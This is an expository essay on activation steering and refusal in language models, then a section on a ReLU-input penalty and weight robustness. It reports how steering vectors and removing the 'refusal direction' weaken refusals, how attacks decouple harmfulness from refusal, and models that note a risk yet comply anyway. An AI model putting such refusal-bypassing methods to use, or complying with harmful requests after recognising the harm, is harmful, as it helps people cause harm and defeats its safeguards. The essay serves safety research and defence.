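Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that developers might use for harmless purposes in *Steering Externalities*. One vector made three models less likely to refuse innocent requests, and another made them answer more often in JSON, a structured data format.

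Both kinds of steering also made the models less safe. When asked directly, with no other attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 2% of 400 harmful requests before steering and 38.5% after steering towards compliance. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rate from zero to 11.5%. The first result is less surprising, since the compliance vector comes from the difference between refusing and complying.

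Xiong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. If a model refuses when a linear score w·h of its activations h is high enough, replacing h with h + αv changes the score by

α⟨w, v⟩,

where ⟨w, v⟩ is another way to write w·v. The distance from the boundary changes by this amount divided by ‖w‖. Suppose w and v have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, and a harmful request lies 3 units inside the refusal region. With α = 10, the steering brings it exactly to the boundary.

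Because this shift is the same for every request, steering with a fixed vector leaves the distance between the harmful and harmless groups unchanged and moves both relative to the boundary, much as changing the offset b does in a support vector machine. JSON steering instead adjusts the activations so that their component along a unit vector u is the same for every request, which removes any difference between the two groups along u. If the line between the group centres is parallel to w and its cosine with u is 0.3, the gap between their average scores shrinks by 0.3², or 9%.

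To show the effect, Xiong and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of one late layer's activations with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. They fitted a line between harmful and harmless requests on the map. Steering towards compliance put 60.8% of the harmful requests on the harmless side, and JSON steering put 58.2%. But t-SNE distorts distances, and a straight line on the map does not correspond to a hyperplane in the original space. The two shares are also nearly equal, although steering towards compliance did more damage to safety. A better test would calculate α⟨w, v⟩ at each layer and compare it with the requests' distances from the boundary in the full activation space.

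Korznikov and colleagues, whom Xiong and colleagues cite, found that steering in random directions can weaken refusals too, which also suggests that movement along w is not the whole explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 4,096 activations per token, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given w, so a random move of length 10 would change the distance from the boundary by only about 0.16. If such moves weaken refusals, they probably do so in some other way, perhaps by pushing the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

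As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues derive the steering vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. In preliminary tests, this reduced the damage to safety and kept the benefits for harmless requests. Based on the formula, a simpler remedy would be to remove the component of v along w, so that the score stays the same. That would work only if w is the direction the model actually uses.

### Whether the model uses the fitted boundary

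A hyperplane can separate two groups of activations without playing any part in the model's decision. Suppose a model has two activations, and harmful requests are centred at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (−2, −2). The natural boundary is where the activations sum to zero. If the model refuses whenever the second activation is positive, the boundary and the model's rule give the same result on ordinary requests. But a harmful request at (5, −1) is 2.8 units inside the harmful side of the boundary, and the model answers it.

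Good separation is weak evidence by itself, because a typical study has many more activation dimensions than prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 600 points in general position whatever their labels. Accuracy on new prompts shows that the activations contain information about harm. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

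Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, and called the result the refusal direction. When they removed it from the activations, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. These experiments are much better evidence of what models use to decide whether to refuse than a fitted boundary is, although other things may also affect the decision.

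In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal direction with a harmfulness direction. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction from the tokens just after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, so a request can score high on harmfulness and low on refusal. One kind of successful attack produced this pattern, a second produced low harmfulness and high refusal scores, and a third lowered both scores. The second kind shows that a high refusal score on the prompt does not guarantee a refusal.

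The written reasoning of other models also shows that they can recognise harm without refusing. Mao and colleagues found that in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers to one set of adversarial prompts, the model noted the risk and then answered anyway. In all the models they examined, the most common pattern was to add a warning and then comply. A wider margin between harmful and harmless requests would do little to prevent these failures.

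Chua and colleagues therefore train the model so that harmfulness and refusal rise together. For a harmful prompt, the loss includes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of the activations with the two directions and m is a target. This is again a hinge loss. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive cosine. Doubling every activation leaves a cosine unchanged, which avoids the scaling problem of hidden-layer margins. The method applies the same loss to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some attacks hide the harm in the prompt and it becomes visible only once the model starts to write. As training changes the activations, the method recalculates the directions.

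After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much better aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them. Prompts from two of the three kinds of attack now scored high on both directions, as ordinary harmful requests do. The average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests. But the loss also has a term that trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, so we can't tell from these rates how much the margin terms contributed.

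### Penalising ReLU inputs near zero

A November 2026 experiment in *Flat oceans* shows what can happen when training enlarges a proxy for robustness to changes in a network's weights. The paper identifies directions in which the weights can move without affecting the outputs for 10,000 training images, as long as the changes are too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off. If switching limits the size of these safe changes, then keeping the units' inputs away from zero should allow larger ones.

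They trained small networks on MNIST with an added penalty, λ times the average of

ln(1 + e^(1 − |z|)),

where z is the input to a ReLU unit. The penalty is largest at z = 0. They then moved the weights in random safe directions and recorded the distance at which the first unit switched and the distance at which the outputs visibly changed, by more than 0.001. The table gives the median distances for three runs at each setting.

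| λ | First switch | Visible change in outputs | Length of weight vector | Training error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316, 0.0316, 0.0316 | 3.16, 3.16, 3.16 | 54 | 0.00008–0.00028 | 96.7–96.9% |
| 0.01 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 3.16, 3.16 | 92 | 0.00048–0.00053 | 96.1–96.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.16, 0.316, 3.16 | 3.16, 3.16, 3.16 | 136–140 | 0.0017–0.0021 | 95.2–95.7% |

The penalty delayed the first switch by a factor of 3 to 100. The distance at which the outputs changed stayed the same in five of the six penalised runs and rose by one step in the other. The researchers tested only distances about a factor of three apart, so they could have missed smaller differences. The weights also grew, and the networks fitted their training data less well.

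In the unpenalised networks, units started switching at a tenth or a hundredth of the distance at which the outputs visibly changed, so the first switches evidently did little harm. A unit whose input goes from −0.001 to 0.001 has switched on, but it passes only 0.001 to the next layer. The penalty mostly removed these early, harmless switches. The penalised networks had fewer switched units by the time their outputs changed, but this did not make the outputs more stable.

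Rescaling a network's layers can also reduce the penalty without changing any output. If rescaling doubles a unit's input from 1 to 2, the penalty on that unit falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and switching the unit takes twice as large a change to its incoming weights. The growth of the weights fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Croce and colleagues' penalty avoids the problem because it uses distances between inputs, which don't depend on the scale of the weights.

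Relative to the size of their weights, the penalised networks mostly did worse. A move of 3.16 is 5.8% of the length of the weight vector in the ordinary networks but only 2.3% at λ = 0.1. The penalty thus delayed switching, its direct target, but produced little or no gain in the stability that later switching was supposed to represent. A margin penalty on activations or weights could fail in the same way, so it needs to be tested directly on whether outputs stay the same when the weights change, or whether predictions withstand an attack on the input.
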